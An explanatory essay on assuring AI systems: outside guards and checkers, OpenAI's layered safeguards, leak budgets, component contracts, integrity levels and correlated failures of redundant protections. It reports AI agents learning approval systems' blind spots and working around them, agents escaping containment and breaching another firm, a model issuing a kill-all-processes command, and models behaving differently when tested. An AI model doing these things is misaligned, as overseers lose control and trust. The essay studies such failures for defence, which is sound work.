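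Bloomfield and Rushby concede that checking is likely to need more AI as the AI's share of the system grows. Conventional software can still check some results; a short program can confirm, for example, that an AI-generated delivery schedule doesn't overload any van. Where it can't, the checker may have to be another model, which they say should differ in design from the model it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable.

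The case for relying on a separate checker is weaker if the checker is also a neural network, because it is then as opaque as the model and the same reasons for distrust apply. The checker may have an easier task, since spotting an account number is simpler than writing a helpful reply, and engineers can test it thoroughly on that task. But the evidence still comes from tests, and the safety argument still relies on a learned component.

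Language-model agents can also search for gaps in their safeguards, a problem that conventional guards, such as a chemical plant's shutdown system, rarely face. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) that a model working for long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around them.

### Four layers with changing weights

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, keeps alignment as one of four layers of protection. The second layer, security and sandboxing, limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach. Blocking safeguards judge requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring looks for unusual behaviour so that people can investigate and intervene. A detailed account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how the weight on each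 layer changes between stages:

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | On employees' real tasks, with access to the internet, Slack messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous actions, and monitoring |
| External deployment | With customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation after the event |

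In the research stage, OpenAI's position is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's. The model may not have finished its safety training, and the company says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The two positions differ once the model leaves isolation. A model needs access to real systems to do useful work, so isolation, the strongest outside protection, has to be relaxed just as the possible harm grows. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move. The need for access is not evidence of alignment, so the review has to show that the evidence for alignment has become strong enough to justify relying on it more.

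The layers are also less separate than their names suggest. OpenAI tests how easy each model is to monitor, and 日本時事新聞 gives the example that a model is easier to catch if it writes its intention to cheat into its reasoning. The monitor is outside the model, but its success depends partly on how the model was trained. In an earlier post, OpenAI said it expected models soon to do most security work, including defending against other models. Its outside protections would then face the same difficulty as Bloomfield and Rushby's AI checkers.

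### The evidence for the combined protections

OpenAI claims that if one layer fails, another will prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can intervene. Most of its evidence concerns one layer at a time.

To test isolation, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. For intervention, it says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. That doesn't include the time someone needs to notice a problem and decide to stop the work.

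OpenAI's agents escaped their containment in the summer of 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring, it raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached another company's systems. This is useful evidence that the monitoring works, although OpenAI built the newer version knowing what had happened.

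OpenAI's July 2026 post describes a test closer to the combined claim. After a long-running model behaved in ways that earlier evaluations had missed, the company improved the model's alignment and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. It then re-ran a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI says the ones they missed were of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no damage only because it timed out before running. The test can't give a failure rate because it covered only a small set of known cases.

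We lack a figure for how often the remaining layers work when one has already failed, which depends on whether the layers share weaknesses. Outside assessors may supply part of it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of the firms, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect it. The assessors have yet to report. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI treats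 full safety cases for training as an aspiration.

### Why rely on the model at all

A filter protects only the deployment that contains it. If the company in the records example builds an excellent filter, another company can buy the same model and leave the filter out. Good behaviour learned in training goes wherever the model goes, but it doesn't necessarily pass to a second model trained on the first one's outputs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how someone can use such training to reproduce a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The second model may then help with requests that the first would have refused, and it can also lack the first model's outside checks.

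The other reason to rely on the model is that some harms have no specification that a program could check against. A guard needs a description of what to stop, but a model that has learned what its developers meant might avoid harms that nobody listed in advance.

But if nobody can say exactly what counts as a mistake, it is also hard to measure how often the model makes one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that no one can test a model in every situation, so developers must rely on substitutes such as fixed sets of test tasks. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The tests therefore help a developer choose the better of two models, but a safety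 case also requires an estimate of how often the chosen model fails.

### The pedestrian and the customer record

In the vehicle example, trusting the model means relying on the detector's measured accuracy, because a detector has no wider intentions to align. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* that this accuracy can't be assured, so safety would have to rest on the guard.

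The simplest guard brakes when the distance to an object in the car's lane is no more than the car's stopping distance. Ignoring delays, the stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 44 mph (19.7 metres per second), the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, and with braking of 7 m/s², the car needs about 28 metres to stop. The rule uses no labels, so the changing labels that misled Uber's software wouldn't have affected it. But the software first placed Elaine Herzberg partly in the lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 30 metres away. A guard that could brake only once she was in the lane would have had about a tenth of a second to spare.

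To brake earlier, the guard has to predict who will step into the road, which probably requires learned perception. It can't brake for everyone near the kerb, because wrongful emergency braking can itself cause severe harm, as Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI*. They also rule out a human backup for this function, since people can't react fast enough. The simple guard is worth having, but the learned detectors must still meet part of the safety requirement.

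Outside checks have an advantage in the records example because a database permission is ordinary software that engineers can analyse. But an e-mail can't be recalled once the recipient has read it, so a monitor that watches for the effects of the agent's actions would catch the problem too late. The system has to check the message before sending it.

Suppose a customer asks why the company suspended her service, and her file contains a neighbour's complaint. The permissions correctly let the agent read the file, and the filter finds no other customer's account number in the reply. But the reply says the complaint came from "someone who lives opposite you", which may identify the neighbour, depending on the street. Nobody can write a complete rule for this, so the company has to rely on the model's discretion, a second model or the human approver.

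The human approver can become as inattentive as the operator in Tempe, yet Havtil, a Norwegian safety regulator, reports in *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry* that many companies it supervises depend on people to watch an AI system and step in. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's alternative for coding agents, in which a second agent approves or refuses actions that leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven, and only three of the refusals ended with a question to the user. The reviewer saves people a great deal of work, but these figures don't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused.

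The company could also remove neighbours' complaints from the files the agent can read. Safety would then depend on a file permission instead of a difficult judgement, but the agent couldn't answer the customer's question.

### What favours each choice

A company can make this choice separately for each hazard. Protection outside the model is better when the dangerous condition can be defined by something the system can measure in time, such as a distance or an account number, and a simple component can act on it. The integrator must also control the deployment so that nobody can leave the protection out. Winther and Fredriksen add that because their guards treat the AI as a black box, it can keep learning without invalidating the safety argument. This benefit doesn't extend to a filter that engineers have tested only against the old model's mistakes.

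More weight has to rest on the model when the harm depends on meaning or context, when many organisations will deploy the model with different protections, or when an adequate checker would need to be about as capable as the model. Interruptions can also shift more of the weight onto the model. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent requests for approval lead users to switch to a mode with no enforced restrictions, where the model's own restraint is the only protection.

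Where controlling a hazard depends on both the model and the parts around it, the company can increase the model's freedom in stages. It can first run the agent on invented records, then have staff read and send its drafts, and only later let it reply to customers directly. Before each step, the company needs evidence that the protections remaining afterwards will work. For example, a month in which staff corrected every bad draft provides little evidence about the agent's safety without them, unless the company also recorded what they corrected.

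## Dividing the safety requirement among the components

Once the company in the records example has chosen its protections, it has to decide how well each one must work. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the resulting requirements "derived safety requirements" in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. These can include an extra function, a backup of a different design, or a certain quality of engineering in a critical component.

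### A budget for leaks

Suppose the company will accept at most one leak per million tasks, where a task is one customer request. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The company could divide the requirement like this:

| Component | What counts as a failure | Highest allowed rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | It tries to send a record to the wrong person | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| Output filter | It passes an attempted leak | 1 in 100 attempted leaks |
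| Human approver | The approver releases a leak that the filter passed | 1 in 10 such leaks |

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

The company will probably measure how well the approver catches leaks in general, but that figure applies to the third row only if the filter and the approver miss leaks independently.

Each rate has its own denominator. The filter's limit applies to attempted leaks, so testing it on ordinary mail would be almost useless. The filter could make only one error in 10,000 messages simply because so few of them contained anything to catch.

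By the 3/n rule from the last section, the company needs 3,000 clean tasks for the model, 300 planted leaks for the filter and 30 for the approver, all without a failure. The company can then be at least 85% confident that all three limits hold.

The company can also require more of one component and less of another. If approvers miss one leak in five, the filter can meet the same total by missing only one in 200. Halving either component's miss rate has the same effect on the total, but a few new rules might halve the filter's misses, while nobody knows a reliable way to halve a tired approver's.

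A budget covers only the routes to harm that someone has included in it. In the fault tree for this example, a wrong entry in the customer directory defeated every protection and affected one message in 10,000. That alone could exceed the budget by a factor of 100. The three rates above multiply to one in a million, so they leave no room for directory errors, and the company has to tighten the rates or remove the shared dependency.

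McDermid and colleagues suggest counting each time a protection is triggered as an incident, and setting targets for these incidents. In the records example, a model at its limit attempts about one leak a day at 1,000 tasks a day, so the company would notice within weeks if the model got much worse. Measuring the rate of completed leaks would take years.

### Contracts between components

The filter's limit of one in 100 might hold only for text it can read. A contract states such conditions explicitly. It is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

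Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, a paper on software for calculating with contracts, represent A, G and the component itself as sets of behaviours. A component M meets the contract if, in every environment E that satisfies A, the two together satisfy G:

M ∩ E ⊆ G for every E ⊆ A

The component may do anything outside A, so engineers can add every behaviour outside A to G without changing what the contract requires. They call a contract in this form saturated, and the rules below apply to saturated contracts.

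The filter's contract might guarantee that no message the filter passes contains another customer's account number, on the assumption that the filter receives the full text of every message and attachment. If a scanned statement arrives as an image, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

Refinement is the rule for replacing one contract with another. Contract 2 refines contract 1 if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

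A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁

A new filter passes this test if, for example, it catches everything the old one caught and can also read images. A filter that catches more leaks on average but works only in English fails if the old one also handled Spanish. The company would then have to revisit every argument that relied on the old filter.

Composition gives the contract of an assembled system. For two components, the rule in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) is:

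G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂)

The second line is equivalent to "if the components keep their guarantees, their assumptions hold". So if one component guarantees something the other assumes, that assumption drops out, and the outside world has to satisfy only the remaining assumptions.

Suppose the company puts a text extractor in front of the filter. The extractor guarantees to pass on all the text in an attachment, including text in images, and assumes that the attachment is in one of twelve file formats. Its guarantee satisfies the filter's assumption, but its own assumption about formats remains. The contract for the whole system includes no assumption about formats, so the composed contract doesn't refine it. Comparing the contracts reveals this gap before anyone sends a file in another format, such as a recording of a customer's phone call, and the company can close it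 by having the mail server reject unsupported formats. The same kind of check would catch the unsafe combination of Spera's two individually safe agents, provided someone had written down that the agent with access to records must keep them out of the shared ticket.

Incer and colleagues also describe the quotient, a calculation that derives a missing component's contract from the contracts of the system and the existing part. If the company has already chosen its model, it can use the quotient to work out what the surrounding parts must do. Those parts may rely on the model's guarantees, but they must make the model's assumptions true and, together with the model, deliver the system's guarantee. The first kind of contract that Pacti supports consists of linear inequalities, which suit delays and distances but cannot express a property such as "contains private information".

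### When components rely on each other

In the vehicle example, sensor fusion can track a pedestrian steadily if the planner doesn't swerve, and a steady track doesn't cause the planner to swerve. Each guarantee depends on the other, which sounds like circular reasoning.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows with two tiny programs that such reasoning is sometimes sound. One program repeatedly sets a variable c to the value of d, and the other repeatedly sets d to the value of c. Both variables start at 0.

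One program copies the variable d into c, another copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. The first program guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is. When the programs run together, both variables stay at 0. The contracts could instead require that c eventually becomes 1, assuming that d eventually becomes 1, and the reverse. Each program would still meet its contract, because it copies whatever it receives, but when the two run together neither variable ever becomes 1.

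If "always 0" is broken, it is broken at a particular moment. The first program to break it would do so while the other was still meeting the requirement, and would therefore violate its own contract. So if both programs meet their contracts, neither ever breaks the requirement. "Eventually 1" has no such moment, because each program can wait indefinitely for the other. Computer scientists use the term "safety property" only for requirements that can only be broken at a definite moment, which is narrower than the usual meaning of safety.

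Under a plain "if A, then G" contract, a component could break its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract if its surroundings broke the assumption later. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. Fusion and the planner can rely on each other if fusion's contract requires it to be steady in each frame as long as the planner was smooth through the previous frame, and the planner's contract has the same form.

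In the records example, suppose the activity monitor suspends the agent once the approver has confirmed a leak, and the approver confirms a leak once the monitor has suspended the agent. Each waits for the other, so both follow their procedures while the agent keeps running. The mistake shows up if each has to act within a minute. Both guarantees then fail at the same instant, so neither outlasts the other and neither component meets its contract. Pacti avoids the problem because it does not combine two components that supply each other's inputs when their assumptions depend on those inputs.

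### Integrity levels

Contracts of this kind are either satisfied or violated, and nobody can prove that a large neural network always satisfies one. Safety standards grade how strong the evidence has to be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, defines four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). A SIL 1 function that operates only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail on fewer than one in 10 demands, and each higher level makes that limit ten times lower.

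ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has its own levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A manufacturer sets the level based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The level below A is QM, for "quality management", which requires only ordinary good practice.

For software, a level prescribes development and verification methods, and a higher level requires more rigorous development and deeper verification. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that existing standards set no target probabilities for software because its faults are systematic rather than random.

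ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer split one demanding requirement between two components that back each other up. An ASIL D requirement can become:

| One component | The other component |
| --- | --- |
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |
| ASIL D | QM |

Each of the two components must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and they must be sufficiently independent. The manufacturer has to show that no shared cause can disable both and that a failure in one can't spread to the other.

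Suppose braking for a pedestrian is an ASIL D requirement. Under the last row, emergency braking would get level D and a learned planner would stay at QM, so the safety requirement would fall on a component outside the model. Under the middle row, there might be two braking channels, one based on the camera and the other on lidar. If both channels pass through the same sensor fusion software, they aren't independent, and the fusion software also needs level D. Fusion and the planner can't split the requirement either, because they form a chain and neither can stop the car alone.

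The table counts two B components as one D by convention, based on experience with conventional engineering, not by multiplication. It is doubtful that this convention works for learned components, because the usual methods for level B, such as reviewing code and testing each unit against its specification, don't reveal which pedestrians a neural network will miss.

### From an error rate to missed frames

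One approach is to give the learned component a failure rate. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts with a tolerable risk for the whole system, which can be set by requiring the system to be at least as safe as a human or a system without AI. A team then works out what would happen if each function deviated from its intended behavior, and uses fault trees to turn the tolerable risk into a limit for each component. For a classifier, the limit applies to the probability that it mislabels a random input. The paper weights inputs by how often they occur in operation, which makes this probability more relevant than accuracy on a convenient set of test images.

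However, it is still an average, and a safe detector can have the same average as a dangerous one. An engineer can find what the vehicle needs by working back from the requirement "do not hit a pedestrian" (the figures are again illustrative).

As in the last section, the car needs about 28 metres to brake to a stop from 44 mph. If processing and brake response take another 0.3 seconds, the car travels six more metres, so fusion must report the pedestrian by the time she is 34 metres away. Suppose the detector has to work from 50 metres and the camera takes ten frames a second. The car moves about two metres between frames, so the detector gets about eight frames before that point. Suppose also that fusion reports a person only after three detections in a row, so that a single false detection doesn't make the car brake.

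The car stops in time if those eight frames include three consecutive detections. One requirement that ensures this is:

*When a pedestrian in the car's path comes within 50 metres, at any speed up to 44 mph, the detector misses at most the first five frames and detects her in the next three.*

Compare two detectors on the same eight frames:

| Detector | Frames (● detected, ○ missed) | Share missed | Result |
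| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | ● ● ○ ● ● ○ ● ● | 25% | Fusion reports nobody, and the car doesn't brake in time |
| Second | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ● ● ● | 62.5% | The car stops in time |

The vehicle using the first detector hits the pedestrian, even though that detector has the lower error rate and never misses two frames in a row. Because of how fusion works, a limit on consecutive misses must therefore be combined with a requirement for steady detection afterwards.

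The engineer could instead change fusion to accept three detections in any five frames. The first detector would then be good enough, but the vehicle would brake more often for things that aren't there. Slowing to 30 mph would also help, because the same calculation then leaves 24 frames.

If a detector misses a person in 3 percent of frames and the misses are independent, about one encounter in 870 will have no run of three detections in its eight frames. If the misses instead come from 3 percent of people whom the detector misses in every frame, the car will fail to brake for three people in 100.

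The requirement also depends on the assumption that no one steps into the car's path less than 34 metres ahead. No detector can help in that case at 44 mph, so the planner has to slow the car beside parked vans and anywhere else people may be hidden.

### Calculating what perception must deliver

Rueß and Burton express this backward reasoning as a formula. Let S be the set of safe states. The weakest precondition of the controller, written wp(controller)(S), contains every picture of the world that would lead the controller to act safely. Perception then has to satisfy:

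perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S) for every x in S

If the car is in a safe state, in other words, perception must give the controller a picture that keeps it safe. The picture needn't be correct. Engineers can also replace the controller without testing perception again, provided the new controller acts safely on every picture that the old one could handle. (Rueß and Burton print this last condition the other way round, which appears to be a slip.)

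Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues automated such a calculation for an experimental aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, 2023). A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the line. A controller uses the two estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within eight metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

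The researchers left the network out of the analysis. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite-state machine and first checked that it was safe with perfect perception. Then they let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and used an algorithm to trace back from every unsafe state to the sequences of estimates that could lead there. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, the least restrictive requirement that still guarantees safety.

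The network chooses one of three ranges for position and one of three for heading, so it has nine possible answers. When the aircraft is well to the right and pointing further right, three of the nine are acceptable: the correct one, "near the centre and pointing right", and "well to the right and pointing straight ahead". All three make the controller turn left. When the aircraft is well to the right but pointing straight ahead, six of the nine are acceptable. An accuracy score would count all of these acceptable answers except the correct one as errors.

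The method also worked with finer divisions. The model with nine possible answers had 99 states, the resulting assumption had seven states, and the calculation took less than a tenth of a second. With 303 possible answers, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a monitor that stops the system when a sequence of estimates violates the assumption. They confirmed by calculation that the modelled aircraft is safe with this monitor. They also used TaxiNet's results on 11,108 images to estimate how often the monitor would intervene. The probability of at least one intervention approaches 1 as the run gets longer, but it rises much more slowly for a more accurate network.

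In the published error profile, the network placed the aircraft correctly in 96% of cases when it was near the centre line, but reported it as central in 68% of cases when it was well to the left. If most test images come from near the line, overall accuracy will look good despite these errors.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the simplified model of the aircraft is, and it treats stopping as safe, which is more plausible on a taxiway than on a motorway. The method produces a single requirement for perception as a whole. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave dividing it among several learned components, such as camera and lidar detectors, to future work, so the engineer in the vehicle example still has to do that by hand.

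### Adding evidence from outside the test

A test result also leaves out errors in the test itself and situations beyond its scope. Kläs and colleagues extend the calculation to include both, using a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. Their target is that it misses a stop sign without giving a warning in at most two of 1,000 cases, with 99.99% confidence. Apart from a negligible term, their formula is:

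p = t(1 − s)(1 − d) + s(1 − g)

Here t is the failure rate shown by testing, s is the probability that the car is outside the intended conditions, d is the share of failures that a run-time check catches, and g is the share of out-of-scope situations that the system detects. The formula assumes that the component always fails outside the intended conditions, because nobody can test it everywhere it shouldn't be used.

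Using testing alone, fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images would be enough. The pass mark is below 200 because of the high confidence level. Kläs and colleagues then add the other factors one at a time, with assumed values:

| What the calculation includes | Highest allowed t | The same if 1 label in 1,000 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use in 0.05% of cases | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
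| A run-time check that catches at least 30% of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| GPS that detects when the car has left Germany | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

In this example, the 30% comes from a check that caught 85 of about 200 failures. That is over 42%, but with so small a sample, we can be 99.99% confident only that the check catches at least 30%. Wrong labels use up much of the allowed failure rate because the calculation assumes that each one hides a missed stop sign. They would do the same in the records example. If the staff who mark the model's test replies overlook a leak in one reply per 2,000, those leaks would use up half of the model's allowance of one in 1,000.

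The formula is useful because it credits run-time checks on the same scale as tests. Its weakest input is s, because it depends partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues also see no sound way to measure how well a general detector of unfamiliar situations works, since nobody has a representative sample of such situations. They recommend using these detectors but giving them no credit in the calculation. The value p is still an average over images, so a car that meets the target could miss one faded sign in every frame of its approach. The engineer has to apply the formula to whole encounters, or add a requirement like the one on consecutive frames.

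### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers vehicles that are unsafe even though nothing has malfunctioned. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Its subjects include deriving safety requirements, data quality, protective architectures and the evidence for a safety argument. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A manufacturer therefore still has to work out its own limit on missed frames.

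ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard. ISO has listed it for revision since 10 February 2026 and has registered a project for the vocabulary part of a new ISO 8800 series.

For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, describes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements, but a planned specification, TS 22440, will. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, the first part of TS 22440 covers the same three uses, and engineers should apply it together with existing functional safety standards. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee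 draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

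## Estimating how often protections fail together

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten protections against the same disaster, each with a 0.1 probability of failure. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in 10 billion. If the failures always coincide, it is 0.1, and nine of the ten protections add nothing. The records example has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its budget of one leak per million tasks comes from multiplying the filter's miss rate by the approver's, which assumes that their misses are independent. Developers such as OpenAI also face this problem when they layer protections and expect one layer to work when another fails.

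Dung and Mai looked for overlaps among seven techniques for making a model safe. Three fit easily into current training: rewarding outputs that people rate highly, rewarding outputs that another AI rates highly, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a task among weaker AIs and uses their combined work to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that answers questions but pursues no goals.

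For each technique, they asked whether seven conditions could defeat it:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers won't bear the technique's cost | 2 | 1 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early on to feign good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, spreads to others | 4 | 0 |
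| Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |

(Dung and Mai's text says that iterated amplification may also be prone to deception and collusion, which would add one to each of those rows.)

The three techniques that fit current training share five of the seven conditions, so a developer who combines them gets much less than three separate protections. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only dangerous generalisation could defeat both.

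Dung and Mai based this comparison on argument rather than experiment, and they describe the analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain". Finding that two techniques share a failure condition shows that they could fail together, but not how likely that is. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, which they expect to be a useful addition because it works very differently from training.

### A fixed share of common failures

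Engineers often estimate joint failure with the beta-factor model. It assumes that two similar components each fail with probability p, and that a share β of each one's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as a flood that reaches two pumps in the same room. The remaining failures are independent. Then:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each component fails once in 100 demands, so that p = 0.01, the results are:

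| β | Probability that both fail |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

If just 1% of failures have a common cause, the joint failure rate doubles. At 10%, common causes account for nearly all of it, which changes which improvements are worth making. Halving p would cut the joint rate to a quarter if the components were independent, but at β = 0.1 it only cuts it to about half. Adding a third component exposed to the same common causes would barely help, while moving one pump to another room might help a great deal.

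The model's accuracy depends on the value of β. Operating records can provide this value for equipment that many plants have used for years, but a company with a new language-model filter and a new approval procedure has no such records. The filter and the approver also fail at different rates and for different reasons, so a formula for two similar components fits them badly.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

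A second approach starts from the inputs. A program that fails on an input will fail on it again in the same circumstances, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that probability still applies because we don't know which inputs will arrive. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may not repeat a mistake exactly, but it too fails more often on some inputs than on others.

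Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built a model on this idea. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, both their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, the square of the average failure rate, is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty. A variance can't be negative, so two separately written programs fail together at least as often as they would under independence. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the two rates are equal only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Keeping the programmers apart therefore doesn't make their programs' failures independent.

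Suppose one input in 20 is hard, a fifth of programmers get each hard input wrong, and everyone gets the other inputs right. Each program fails on 1% of inputs on average. Two programs fail together on 0.05 × 0.2², or 0.2%, of inputs, which is 20 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

Voting can make errors more likely on some inputs. If each program has probability θ of being wrong on input x, the majority of three programs is wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. This is less than θ when θ is below one half, and greater when θ is above it. So if most programmers would get an input wrong, a single program is more likely to get it right than a vote of three.

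The filter and the approver find different things difficult, so each needs its own function. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the same cases are hard for both:

P(both miss) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Take the leak budget again, where the filter may miss 1% of attempted leaks and the approver 10%. Suppose 5% of attempted leaks are hard, perhaps because the model has paraphrased the record and left out the account number. (These figures are illustrative.)

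| Attempted leaks | Filter misses | Approver misses | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard (5%) | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Easy (95%) | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| All | 1% | 10% | 0.8% |

Both components still meet their limits when the company tests them separately. But together they miss 0.8% of attempted leaks instead of 0.1%, and the system leaks eight records per million tasks instead of one. The approver catches 90% of leaks in general but only 20% of those the filter misses.

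In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller generalise Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by different methods, and show that these differences can lower the chance of simultaneous failure. Under forced diversity, a project requires its teams to use different languages, tools or techniques, instead of just keeping the teams apart. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, the aim is for what is difficult for one method to be easy for another. The covariance can then be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* for hardware whose failure probability varies with its surroundings.

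In the vehicle example, suppose an ordinary camera misses 2% of pedestrians at night and none by day, while a heat-sensing camera misses 2% by day, when the road is as warm as a person, and none at night. If half of all encounters happen at night, each camera misses 1% overall. If their failures were independent, both cameras would miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, but in this case they never do. Real sensors are unlikely to fail under such completely separate conditions, but the engineer still learns more from asking when each one fails than from comparing their average accuracy.

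### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether failures are independent in N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most versions give.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests, then ran all 27 on the same million test cases. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

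The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst passed 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 126 times (calculated from the published test statistic). On two tests, eight programs failed.

Certain pairs of programs shared far more failures than chance would explain. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936, including all 323 that the Virginia program failed. We would expect them to share less than one failure by chance.

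Some shared failures came from the same mistake in reasoning. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but considered only one of the two angles that make a line, 0 and 180 degrees. Other shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own study, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

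Knight and Leveson replied that a voting system compares outputs, so the relevant measure is how often programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. They found no sign that the critics had tested this. They also noted that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, they added, had since tested 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

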